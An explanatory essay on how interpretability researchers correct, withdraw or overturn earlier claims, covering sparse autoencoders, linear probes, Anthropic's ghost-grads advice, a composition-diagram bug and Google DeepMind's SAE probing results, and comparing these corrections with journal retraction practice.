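# How interpretability researchers publicly correct and update their earlier claims

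## What counts as a correction, and where interpretability results are published

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal activity produces its behaviour. Its results often appear on laboratories' own websites and on discussion forums, where authors can edit a page long after people have read it. In one case, researchers changed the title of a forum post after their results turned negative, with no journal editor involved in the decision.

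### Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and baselines

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Nobody can simply read meanings off these numbers, and even a single neuron, one unit of the model, may respond to unrelated things. In the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Chris Olah describe a neuron that fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". They found it in a small model they had trained to keep few neurons active, which was meant to make each neuron respond to only one thing.

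A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt to get around this. Researchers train this second network to reproduce a model's activations using only a few active units from a large set. Each unit is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept.

Suppose a model has just read the word "Lisbon" and its activation is the list (3, 2, 4). An SAE might have ten latents, each with its own fixed direction, which is also a list of three numbers. Latent 4 has the direction (1, 0, 1) and latent 9 the direction (0, 2, 1). If latent 4 is active at strength 3, latent 9 at strength 1 and the other eight at zero, the SAE's output is

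3 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 2, 1) = (3, 2, 4)

which matches the original. A researcher who had noticed that latent 4 fires on text about Portugal and latent 9 on text about capital cities would read the activation as "Portugal" plus "capital city". Real SAEs are far larger and never reproduce the activation exactly. Training trades accuracy of the copy against the number of latents in use. Some latents also stop activating altogether. These dead latents contribute nothing and still cost computing power, and Anthropic found that they can easily make up more than half of a very large SAE.

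A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then fit one weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present. A probe needs labelled examples and finds only the property the researchers chose, whereas an SAE needs no labels and might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

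Probes take little compute and are familiar to researchers, so they make a natural baseline, the simpler or established method against which a new one is compared. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used probes as a baseline when they tested whether SAE latents help to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They included an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data of a different kind from the training data. Their test prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, that had not appeared in training. Such a test matters because a classifier can succeed by detecting differences unrelated to harm. The team's harmful and harmless prompts came from two different collections, and a probe could tell them apart by small formatting differences alone, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

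### Why claims about latents are easy to get wrong

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers can't check whether an SAE's latents are correct. Smith and colleagues say this is why it is unclear how well SAEs work, and they are not sure that "true concepts" exist at all. They do think SAEs find far more structure than chance would produce. But the latents that activate on an arbitrary sentence often have no clear explanation, and weak activations are especially hard to interpret.

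The difficulty shows up even in tiny networks. Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs on networks that classify handwritten digits and got latents that looked meaningful, with several for each digit, matching slightly different ways of drawing it. These might have been templates that the network used, or just clusters of similar images. The team had hoped to see an "elbow", a number of latents beyond which the SAE's copy stops improving much, since that would have hinted at a true count, but they found none. To get an accurate copy, they needed either about as many latents as there were images in the dataset or a large number active at once. The best evidence that the network did use these templates was that a latent for "0" also raised the network's output for "0", but the team left the question open.

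Another way to get ground truth is to build a model whose workings are known in advance. Google DeepMind's team tried this with Tracr, a tool that compiles an ordinary program into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They needed to compress the resulting models first, and came to suspect that this may be very hard to do without changing the algorithm. A second toy model was too simple to be informative about language models.

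Researchers therefore rely on proxy measures. They count how many latents are active at once, or replace the real activation with the SAE's copy and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They also ask a language model to describe what each latent responds to and score how well the description predicts its activity. Google DeepMind considers this last method useful but warns that it may introduce systematic biases. Human judgement can also be wrong. In one instance, the company's Gemini model found a pattern in a latent that the researchers had thought uninterpretable.

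Smith and colleagues point out that the usual score samples all latents equally, however often they fire. If 990 of an SAE's 1,000 latents were clear but rarely fired, and the other 10 were muddled but fired on almost every word, the SAE would score about 99 per cent, even though much of its activity on any given sentence would remain unexplained.

Examples can mislead in the same way. When Anthropic published a list of latents from an eight-layer model, with entries such as "causes of death" and "violence detector", its researchers said they had looked for latents relevant to safety and that the list was very far from a random sample. They suggested reading the labels like a biologist's field notes. A reader who missed this advice could conclude that the typical latent is as clear as those listed.

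A weak baseline can also bias a comparison toward the new method, just as a badly trained SAE can bias it toward the baseline. After disappointing first results, Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chat data to make the comparison fairer. They also acknowledged that they may have helped the linear probes by using SAEs to find and remove formatting quirks in the data, which the probes might otherwise have relied on. The SAEs still did worse, and the team could not say why. Without ground truth, a negative result is almost as hard to interpret as a positive one. Here, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find, or it may have one that the SAE missed.

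### Five kinds of correction

Claims can be wrong in many ways, so researchers revise them for quite different reasons. It helps to distinguish five kinds of revision.

- Fixing an error means repairing something that was wrong on the day of publication, such as a bug or a miscalculation. Elhage and colleagues did this for a diagram that a software bug had distorted.
- Withdrawing advice means telling readers to stop relying on a recommendation, even if the experiment behind it ran as described. Anthropic later put a line above its write-up of "ghost grads", a technique for reviving dead latents, to tell readers that the team's views had changed. Informal tips of this sort can be expensive to follow, since ghost grads roughly doubles the computing needed to train an SAE.
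- Reversing a conclusion means publishing a later result that contradicts an earlier one. The authors of the reversal may be the original team or somebody else, and the original measurements may still be accurate.
- Retracting a publication means formally declaring that people should no longer rely on its findings.
- Changing priorities means announcing that a team will work less on a method, without withdrawing any particular result. Smith and colleagues did so when they moved away from fundamental SAE research while keeping SAEs as a tool.

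A correction note is a visible statement on the original page, and it can be used for any of the first three. A reversal can instead appear in a new paper while the original page stays unchanged, so someone who finds only the original page won't learn about the reversal.

Scientific journals have firmer rules for correcting and retracting papers. Many follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a body that advises editors. COPE (2020) tells editors to consider retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of fabrication or a major honest error such as a miscalculation. Retraction is usually inappropriate if the main findings still hold and a correction would fix the problem. Similarly, under the publisher PLOS's *Corrections and Retractions* policy, an error in an article's content qualifies for a correction only if the overall results and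 conclusions still hold. Editors can also issue an expression of concern, which, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*, suits cases where the concerns are credible but the evidence is inconclusive.

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) say that a retraction notice should link to the article, name whoever is retracting it, give the reason and be free to read. They also say that retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. Much of the 2025 revision deals with fraud. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the main reason for the revision was systematic abuse of peer review, including by paper mills, which are businesses that produce fraudulent papers. Little of this helps a laboratory that has honestly changed its mind about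 its own method.

The journal rules fit interpretability badly. COPE gives the final decision on a retraction to the editor, but a laboratory's website or a forum post usually has no independent editor. The rules also depend on whether findings are reliable, while many interpretability claims fail even though no measurement was wrong. Suppose a team reports that SAEs beat a certain baseline, and a year later someone tries a stronger baseline and the advantage disappears. The numbers in the first paper are still correct, but they no longer support its conclusion. By PLOS's test, that is too much for a correction, yet the paper hardly looks like the seriously flawed work that retractions are meant for. Whether and how it is updated depends largely on the authors and on what their publishing format allows.

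### From Distill to lab updates

Several of the field's formats go back to Distill, an online machine-learning journal that launched in 2017 and specialised in interactive articles. The editors kept each article on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and its history of changes (Distill, 2018), so readers could see how an article had changed since publication and propose fixes. In an "Updates and Corrections" line at the foot of articles, the journal asked readers to report mistakes there. Under Distill's review policy, readers could also raise concerns after publication, and if an author ignored a significant one, the journal might display it in the article's margin. The editors had no settled procedure for misconduct, and planned to consult the community and look to COPE and to journals such as PLOS.

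In 2019 Olah and Ludwig Schubert invited researchers to test a much-discussed paper on adversarial examples (inputs with tiny alterations that fool a network) and criticise it in the journal. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) contains six comments and the original authors' replies. Some commenters spent weeks on replications. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced central experiments. Nakkiran also built adversarial examples that behaved like plain "bugs", which narrowed the paper's thesis without overturning it.

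The following year Distill opened its Circuits thread, a collection of short articles on the inner workings of one vision model, interspersed with critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. The editors called it a living document and asked readers to treat it as early, exploratory research. The journal later went on hiatus, and its editors described burnout among the volunteers and a loss of faith in the journal model (Distill, 2021). They now thought self-publication was better for most papers, and they doubted how well ordinary peer review catches errors. They had learned from the discussion articles that reviewers put in far more effort when they believe a paper matters to the community.

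By December 2021 Olah was leading interpretability work at Anthropic, and that month the company's researchers published *A Mathematical Framework* on their own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its "Comments & Replications" section, which Elhage and colleagues trace to the original Circuits thread and to Distill's discussion article, is for comments and replications from outsiders and updates from the authors. In this paper it contains Olah's summary of follow-up research as of February 2023 and the signed correction of the diagram. The authors also thank, by name, readers who reported typos and broken links. Distill's moderators could press an issue that an author preferred to ignore, but that safeguard seems to have been lost in the move to the Transformer Circuits site, where Anthropic hosts the criticism of its own papers.

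Comments on old papers are also easy to miss, because few people go back to look for them. Anthropic tried to deal with this in January 2024 by listing newly added comments in its *Circuits Updates*. These updates are less formal than papers and contain preliminary experiments and minor points that the team may never write up as papers. The researchers ask readers to treat the updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

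Google DeepMind's interpretability team publishes updates on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and credits Anthropic's updates as the inspiration. Its updates include replications and negative results that fell short of the team's bar for a paper. The team tries to state its confidence in each result and warns readers, "We expect to be wrong about at least some of the things in here!" Warnings like these make it easier to change course later, but readers can't learn from them which results have since failed.

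On the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, authors can edit a post, including its title, at any time, and readers can object in the comments. Careful authors mark what they changed. If an edit is unmarked, new readers may not know that the post ever claimed something else. On the preprint server arXiv, authors can replace a paper, but each replacement gets a new version number and the earlier versions stay available for comparison. The same research often appears first as a post and some months later as an arXiv paper, and correcting one does not update the other.

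## Correcting errors and outdated advice on the original page

One of the most thorough correction notes in interpretability concerns a diagram in *A Mathematical Framework*, Anthropic's 2021 paper. The diagram shows how the parts of a small, two-layer language model pass information to one another. A bug in the researchers' software made the diagram simpler than it should have been.

### A matrix identity used in the wrong place

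The parts in the diagram are attention heads, which copy information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Second-layer heads can use what first-layer heads have copied, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Potter" and later reaches "Mrs" again. A first-layer head has already tagged "Potter" as following "Mrs". A second-layer head, called an induction head, detects that tag and makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next.

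To estimate how strongly two heads compose, the researchers multiplied the heads' matrices and took the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They divided this by the norms of the separate matrices to get a score between 0 and 1, then subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices.

The full products are large, so the team wrote a library that took shortcuts. One shortcut moves a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which leaves a much smaller result to work with. This is harmless for the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and for the eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions), because AB and BA have the same trace and the same non-zero eigenvalues. The library applied the shortcut to the Frobenius norm as well, where it fails. Take these two matrices, with each inner bracket as a row:

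A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

AB contains only zeros, while BA = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Both have a trace of 0 and 0 as their only eigenvalue, but the Frobenius norm of AB is 0 and that of BA is 1. Swapping the order would change the composition score from the lowest possible value to the highest. Elhage and colleagues suspect that whoever wrote the code applied the rule for eigenvalues to singular values, which determine the Frobenius norm.

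By luck, the wrong calculation still measured something meaningful, namely how much an induction head's search uses the same directions that the first-layer head moves its data into. Induction heads are supposed to do this, so they stood out strongly in the diagram, while other kinds of composition became less visible.

The corrected diagram still shows the link between induction heads and the first-layer head that tags each word with the previous one. It also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several words, so the model contains more composition than the paper had reported. The paper's account of induction heads still holds, partly because other tests also supported it. The heads behaved as predicted on random sequences repeated three times, and another test used eigenvalues, for which the shortcut is valid.

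The authors put a box headed "Correction" directly above the faulty diagram. It mentions the bug and refers readers to a comment at the end of the page, where Olah explains the mathematics and shows the old and new plots. Neither the box nor the comment has a date. The authors did not change the surrounding text, so the claim that only one first-layer head takes part in significant composition still appears just below the diagram.

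### Ghost grads, from recommendation to disuse

Anthropic's advice on ghost grads, a technique for dealing with dead latents, went out of date within three months. For each latent, an SAE computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the error. If a latent's sum is −3, raising it slightly to −2.9 still gives zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. A latent whose sum is negative on every input is therefore dead and can't recover.

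The older remedy was resampling, in which researchers periodically find the dead latents and give them new weights suited to inputs that the SAE copies badly. In January 2024 Anthropic's Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton recommended ghost grads instead. At each training step, the method does the following:

1. Run the SAE as usual and subtract its copy from the real activation. The remainder is what the live latents failed to capture.
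2. Run the SAE again with only the dead latents, defined as those that have not fired for 2 million tokens (words or word fragments), and with an exponential function in place of ReLU.
3. Scale the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the remainder.
4. Measure the squared difference between this output and the remainder, scale it to match the SAE's ordinary copying error, and add it to the total that training tries to reduce.

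The exponential is always positive and always slopes upwards. A sum of −3 now gives about 0.050 and a sum of −2.9 about 0.055, so a small change in the sum changes the output, which gives training a gradient to follow. Since the dead latents' output is always shorter than the remainder, the error tends to fall as their sums rise. This pushes dead latents towards firing again, in directions the SAE reconstructs poorly.

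Jermyn and Templeton reported that very few latents died, and often none. With the same number of live latents, their SAEs performed as well as or better than those trained with resampling.

In February, Tom Conerly of Anthropic disclosed that a bug in the team's code had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, and that removing it made the training loss worse. Conerly added that ghost grads had helped a lot on one-layer models but had made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. The team did not understand well why or when the method helped.

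By March, Anthropic's researchers had made other changes to their training process, including bug fixes, and no longer saw meaningful improvements from several techniques they had recommended earlier. They maintained that the techniques had helped with the old process. In April, Anthropic published the new process, which used neither ghost grads nor resampling because fewer than 1 per cent of latents were dead at the end of training. The team thought the most important change was a new version of the penalty that limits how many latents are active. But they had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear which ones made ghost grads unnecessary.

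Google DeepMind researchers had meanwhile tried ghost grads, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan described the results in a post written with Conmy, Nanda and other teammates. Ghost grads kept latents alive and worked better than training with no remedy, but resampling typically did better. For a given number of active latents, language models predicted text more accurately when they ran on reconstructions from SAEs trained with resampling. Jermyn and Templeton had compared the methods at equal numbers of live latents, so the two results conflict less directly than they seem to.

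Rajamanoharan then differentiated the extra term and found a likely flaw. The method pushes each dead latent harder when fewer latents are dead. In a large SAE, a single dead latent gets a push orders of magnitude stronger than it would if a large share of latents were dead. Multiplying the term by the fraction of dead latents (0.1 if 10 per cent are dead) removes this effect, and this change made ghost grads competitive with resampling. Similar results held for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

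The flaw may also explain why Anthropic's bug helped. If the code treats all latents as dead, each one gets a weaker push. Results with the original method kept improving as Rajamanoharan extended this initial phase from 0 to 100,000 steps, but the length of the phase hardly mattered with the rescaled version. Google DeepMind's team still saw no compelling reason to give up resampling.

Anthropic added notes to its earlier pages. On the January page, the line "Our views on ghost grads have changed" appears under the heading "Ghost Grads: An improvement on resampling", followed by a pointer to the March update. The February page has the same line, and a similar one above a list of other training tips. The notes are hard to miss, but they omit how and when the team's views changed. A reader who goes straight from the January page to the March update also misses the bug disclosed in February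 and the explicit statement in April that the team no longer used the method.

Outdated tips can spread quickly. One of the February tips was to use 0 for beta1, a setting of the training algorithm. Google DeepMind's team made this its default after finding that it sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. Anthropic's own April recipe set beta1 to 0.9.

Researchers kept using the idea behind ghost grads after Anthropic dropped its recommendation. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers described a similar extra term that uses a limited number of dead latents, typically 512. It adds about 10 per cent to the computation required, whereas ghost grads roughly doubled it. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses a close relative of OpenAI's version by default, under the name "Ghost Grad".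 *Aligned Training* (2026) lists ghost gradients among the standard remedies for dead latents, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts OpenAI's version to a newer kind of network. These later uses don't contradict Anthropic's finding, which was only that ghost grads no longer helped in its own setup. But the shared name makes it easy to confuse the version Anthropic dropped with the ones other researchers still use.

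### A bug that smaller SAEs had hidden

Other people had begun using ghost grads within days of the January update. On 2 February, Bloom (2024) released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom, whose training time had fallen from 20 hours to three, listed ghost grads first among the methods that had helped most.

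Within a day, a reader pointed out an error in the code, and Bloom put an update at the top of the post on the Alignment Forum. The code computed exp(ReLU(x)) instead of exp(x). ReLU turns any negative sum into 0, and the exponential then turns 0 into 1, so sums of −3 and −2.9 both give 1. Every dead latent therefore produced the same output on every input, and the weights that determine when it fires got no gradient, which was the problem the exponential was meant to solve. Bloom admitted in the update that this made the good results quite surprising.

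Bloom then ran ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, and explained the surprise in a second update. Bloom had believed that ghost grads worked, and so had cut each SAE from about 50,000 latents to about 25,000. A smaller SAE tends to have fewer dead latents anyway. The last six layers had no dead latents, so the numbers showed no sign of a fault. Bloom still considered the SAEs quite good, and found that a correct implementation did reduce the number of dead latents.

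In the second update, Bloom apologised for the confusion and promised to edit the rest of the post. The paragraph where Bloom credits ghost grads with the faster training now ends with a note, marked "Edit", that the smaller size had hidden the bug. Further down, however, the post still contains the claim that the share of dead latents is far lower than anyone could get without ghost grads.

A podcast feed still carries Bloom's original post without the updates. On *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Bloom (username jbloom) still told users that the SAEs used ghost gradients to avoid dead neurons and did not mention the bug.

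A more serious limitation appears only in the comments on the Alignment Forum post. One commenter tried to reproduce Bloom's figures and got a prediction error of 5.95 for one layer instead of 3.33. Another researcher, Logan Riggs, traced the gap to the length of the test passages. Bloom had used passages of 128 tokens, and the SAEs do much worse on longer ones. The table in the post is accurate for short passages, but people who don't read the comments won't learn about this limitation.

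Others besides Bloom got ghost grads wrong. The unsigned *A note on ghost grads* describes a different mistake in a couple of independent implementations. They added the SAE's bias, a constant term, to the dead latents' output before comparing it with the remainder. Jermyn and Templeton had described this step as a second pass of the SAE using just the dead latents, which a programmer could easily take to include the bias.

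### A missing square root

In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers published another training recipe, this time with an error in a formula. The recipe sets the SAE's starting weights at random within a range that depends on n, the number of values in the model's activation. The page originally gave the range as −1/n to 1/n, but the correct range is −1/√n to 1/√n. If n is 4,096, the published limit is 1/4,096, which is 64 times smaller than the correct limit of 1/64.

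The correct formula gives each latent's direction a starting length of about 0.58 for any n, while the wrong one gives about 0.009 when n is 4,096. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe used starting lengths between 0.05 and 1, so anyone who copied the wrong formula would have started far below that range.

The team fixed the formula and added a sentence under the authors' names that gives both versions. They said they "incorrectly wrote" the range on the page, which suggests that their own code was right. They did not say how the smaller weights would affect an SAE, so a reader who had already trained one with those weights could not tell whether to retrain it.

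### What a good correction note contains

The four cases differ a good deal in what they tell the reader.

| Case | Error | Effect | Date of note | Old version | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition diagram | Explained with formulas | Explained | None | Kept beside the new plot | Above the diagram, with details at the end of the page |
| Ghost grads | Not described in the note | Left to the March update | None | Kept | Under the section headings |
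| GPT-2 Small SAEs | Shown in code | Explained after further tests | "Last night" in the first update, none in the second | Kept, with a marked edit | Top of the post and in one paragraph |
| Starting weights | Both formulas given | Not described | None | Replaced, but quoted in the note | Under the authors' names |

A good note helps both new readers and people who have already used the old version. People who used the old version need to know exactly what was wrong and what the error affects. Anyone who had borrowed Bloom's code could search it for the faulty expression, and anyone who had copied Anthropic's starting weights could spot the missing square root. Olah's comment on the composition diagram is the most useful of the four on the effects of an error, because it covers both the conclusion that still held and the one that changed.

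When researchers withdraw advice, their reason matters as much as the decision. Anthropic could have replaced its line about changed views with something like "Since April 2024 we have not used ghost grads, because few latents die under our new training setup." A reader with an older setup could then have seen the technique might still be worth trying.

None of the notes has a calendar date, so someone who copied the starting weights from Anthropic's page in, say, February 2025 can't tell whether the page was already correct. Adding a date takes almost no effort. In the Google DeepMind post that contains the ghost-grads replication, a paragraph about software begins with "EDIT 31/7/24", although that edit only announces the team's code release.

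Keeping the old text lets readers check the original claim, and a note beside the faulty passage reaches people who arrive by a direct link or skip the introduction. But authors also need to look for other places where they repeated the claim. Elhage et al. and Bloom each marked the main error clearly but left a sentence further down that still relied on it.

In July 2025 Anthropic published Olah's *Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features*, which restates ideas from the 2021 paper to make them clearer but withdraws none of them. In 2021 the team had no way to extract individual concepts from a model's activations, so they described attention heads through the eigenvalues of matrices. Olah now describes the same heads in terms of concepts. For instance, a copying head turns "the text contains X" into "say X", which is why its matrix has the positive eigenvalues that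 the 2021 paper used as a sign of copying. The piece does not mention the composition diagram, so readers still have to find that correction on the 2021 page.

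## Follow-up experiments that overturned or weakened earlier claims

Marking a bug in a diagram is easier than deciding what to do with a page whose measurements were sound but whose conclusion has failed. For example, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) overturned the conclusion of their own forum post, published a few months earlier as "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!"

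### SAE probes against stronger baselines

The post came out of a two-week research sprint. The authors reasoned that if latents represent concepts, an SAE probe, which uses only a few latents, should need fewer examples than a probe that uses all of the roughly 3,500 numbers in an activation. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 100 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a linear classifier to them.

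They tried this on more than 60 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question such as whether a message is spam, using activations from Google's model Gemma 2 9B. SAE probes beat the best standard method 27 per cent of the time across all datasets and training sizes, and 35 per cent of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. SAE probes looked even better when the researchers flipped some of the training labels. With 30 per cent of labels wrong, SAE probes won on more than 40 per cent of datasets, though the only baseline here was logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe. The researchers found no advantage on out-of-distribution tests. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to practitioners' existing methods.

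A win rate of 27 per cent is less useful than it sounds, because practitioners don't know in advance which datasets will favour the SAE. For the paper, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated the choice a practitioner would face:

1. Train every baseline method on the training data.
2. Pick the method that does best on separate validation data.
3. Record how well that method does on the test data.
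4. Repeat with SAE probes among the candidates, and compare the two test scores.

They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Suppose logistic regression gets 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe gets 0.91 and 0.86. A practitioner choosing by validation AUC would pick the SAE probe, and their test AUC would be 0.03 lower than with logistic regression.

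Something similar happened on the paper's 113 real datasets. When training data was plentiful and balanced, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of them, and the average test score fell slightly. When data was scarce or unbalanced, the procedure sometimes picked SAE probes for dozens of datasets, but they still brought no average gain.

The advantage with wrong labels also disappeared. For this test, the authors compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because a practitioner with bad labels can't trust the validation data. It is hard to say which change made the difference, since they had added datasets, switched to a much smaller SAE, and averaged scores instead of counting wins.

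On out-of-distribution tests, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. In a French translation of the text, the latent did not fire on the phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64.

The clearest example of an advantage that later disappeared involves probes that read a whole prompt, unlike the probes described so far, which used only the activation at the last token. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. For the SAE probes, they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which is called max-pooling. They did the same with each number in the raw activation for their baseline, which made the baseline weak because a single number in the activation is rarely meaningful by itself.

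Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one, which learns where in the prompt to look. It has two lists of weights, q and v. If x_t is the activation at token t, the probe's output is

Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

The weights in q determine how much attention each token gets, and those in v are used to classify the prompt. In a three-token prompt where only the middle token matters, q scores of 0, 3 and 0 give the tokens about 5, 91 and 5 per cent of the attention. If their v scores are −1, 2 and −1, the output is about 1.7, a clear "yes". A probe that used only the last token would output −1.

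The authors ran the comparison on 60 randomly chosen datasets:

| SAE probe reads | Baselines read | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole prompt, by max-pooling | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Either, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The results up to the second row show a ninefold improvement, but much of it came from using more of the prompt, which a probe can do without an SAE.

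The post's most appealing examples used latents to find faults in datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled as correct in a well-known grammar dataset. In another dataset, a latent that seemed to separate ChatGPT's writing from human writing mostly detected full stops, and the ChatGPT samples more often ended with one. The authors later also found both problems using logistic regression, though they said existing SAE tools had made the job considerably easier. In the paper, the single grammar latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

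The authors put a note dated February 2025 on the forum post. They wrote that their results were now "substantially more negative", linked to the paper and recorded the old title. The note is clearer than most of the correction notes on Anthropic's pages. It slightly overstates the reversal, since the authors say that baselines worked equally well in the case studies and leave out the grammar latent's remaining advantage. They also left the original text in place below, including the conclusion that SAE probes are a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, which the note contradicts.

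The old finding also continued to appear after the note. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues summarised this work as showing an advantage for SAE probes when labels are highly corrupted, and potentially when data is scarce. That summary is closer to the original post than to the paper, even though Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the paper and the summary.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

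The March post contained its own negative result. Google DeepMind's team had expected a probe on a few latents to pick out the concept of harmful intent, ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so handle unfamiliar prompts better.

Smith and colleagues trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts. They attached jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They also wrapped some harmful text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting violent language. The out-of-distribution prompts had different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

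A dense probe, which is a linear probe on the whole activation, was nearly perfect even on the out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. The best single latent could not even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the OOD prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

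The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation rather than the activation itself. This probe did worse on the OOD prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. In the detailed results, however, the team described the remaining gap as generally small for probes with five or more latents.

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the team's change of priorities. They also cited the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues and negative results from two other projects, one on removing dangerous knowledge from models and one on steering models' behaviour. They thought that the few successes against proper baselines mostly involved niche or contrived tasks, and that good uses should have been easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

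These results are less independent than they look, because researchers with similar views about which tasks matter worked on several of the experiments. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on the probing paper, and their teammate Arthur Conmy co-wrote the study on removing knowledge. This overlap doesn't make any of the experiments wrong.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the choice of test. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, Marks would not expect probes on a few of its latents to generalise much better than dense probes. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find those concepts. Marks thought it would be fairer to let a person inspect the latents and exclude the irrelevant ones, since that uses people's ability to interpret them.

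Nanda replied that his view rested on several failed applications and known faults of SAEs, and that his team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. But if SAEs are justified as practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted an SAE probe that came close to the dense probe, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, whatever the reason.

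Marks seems right about what the experiment can show. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat linear probes on out-of-distribution data. Nanda's argument is still a reason to spend less time on SAEs, because a team that wants to detect harmful requests can use a probe, which takes less compute. Marks also agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts had "a big update to make". The exchange took place on X, and Marks copied it into the comments under the post.

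In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team went further and announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on concrete safety problems. Engels, who had co-led the SAE probing paper, was a co-author. The team advised researchers to start with simple methods such as prompting and probing, and to design new ones only after those had failed. This seems to be the team's latest public statement of its priorities.

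A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift on Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had historically aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, but now concentrated more on research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. Its reasons included a growing need to investigate misbehaving models and the worry that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Neither reason implies that the team's earlier results were wrong.

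SAEs are still widely used despite all this. Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most current interpretability tools are built on SAEs, probes and a few other methods, and that few tools work with a model's own neurons.

### The return to neurons

Researchers had turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described a neuron in a vision model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. They attributed such cases to superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron responds to a mixture of concepts. In 2023 Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. In an OpenAI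 project the same year, about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. In 2026 several groups challenged the view that neurons are too hard to interpret.

In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents for circuits, the sets of connected units that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers can therefore trace circuits through the model's own neurons without training a second network first. The authors say they are revising the belief that neurons are uninterpretable, which had led earlier researchers to use SAEs for this work. However, sparsity alone doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning, because a circuit could consist of a few neurons that each do several jobs.

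In October Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treated each neuron as two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activations. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

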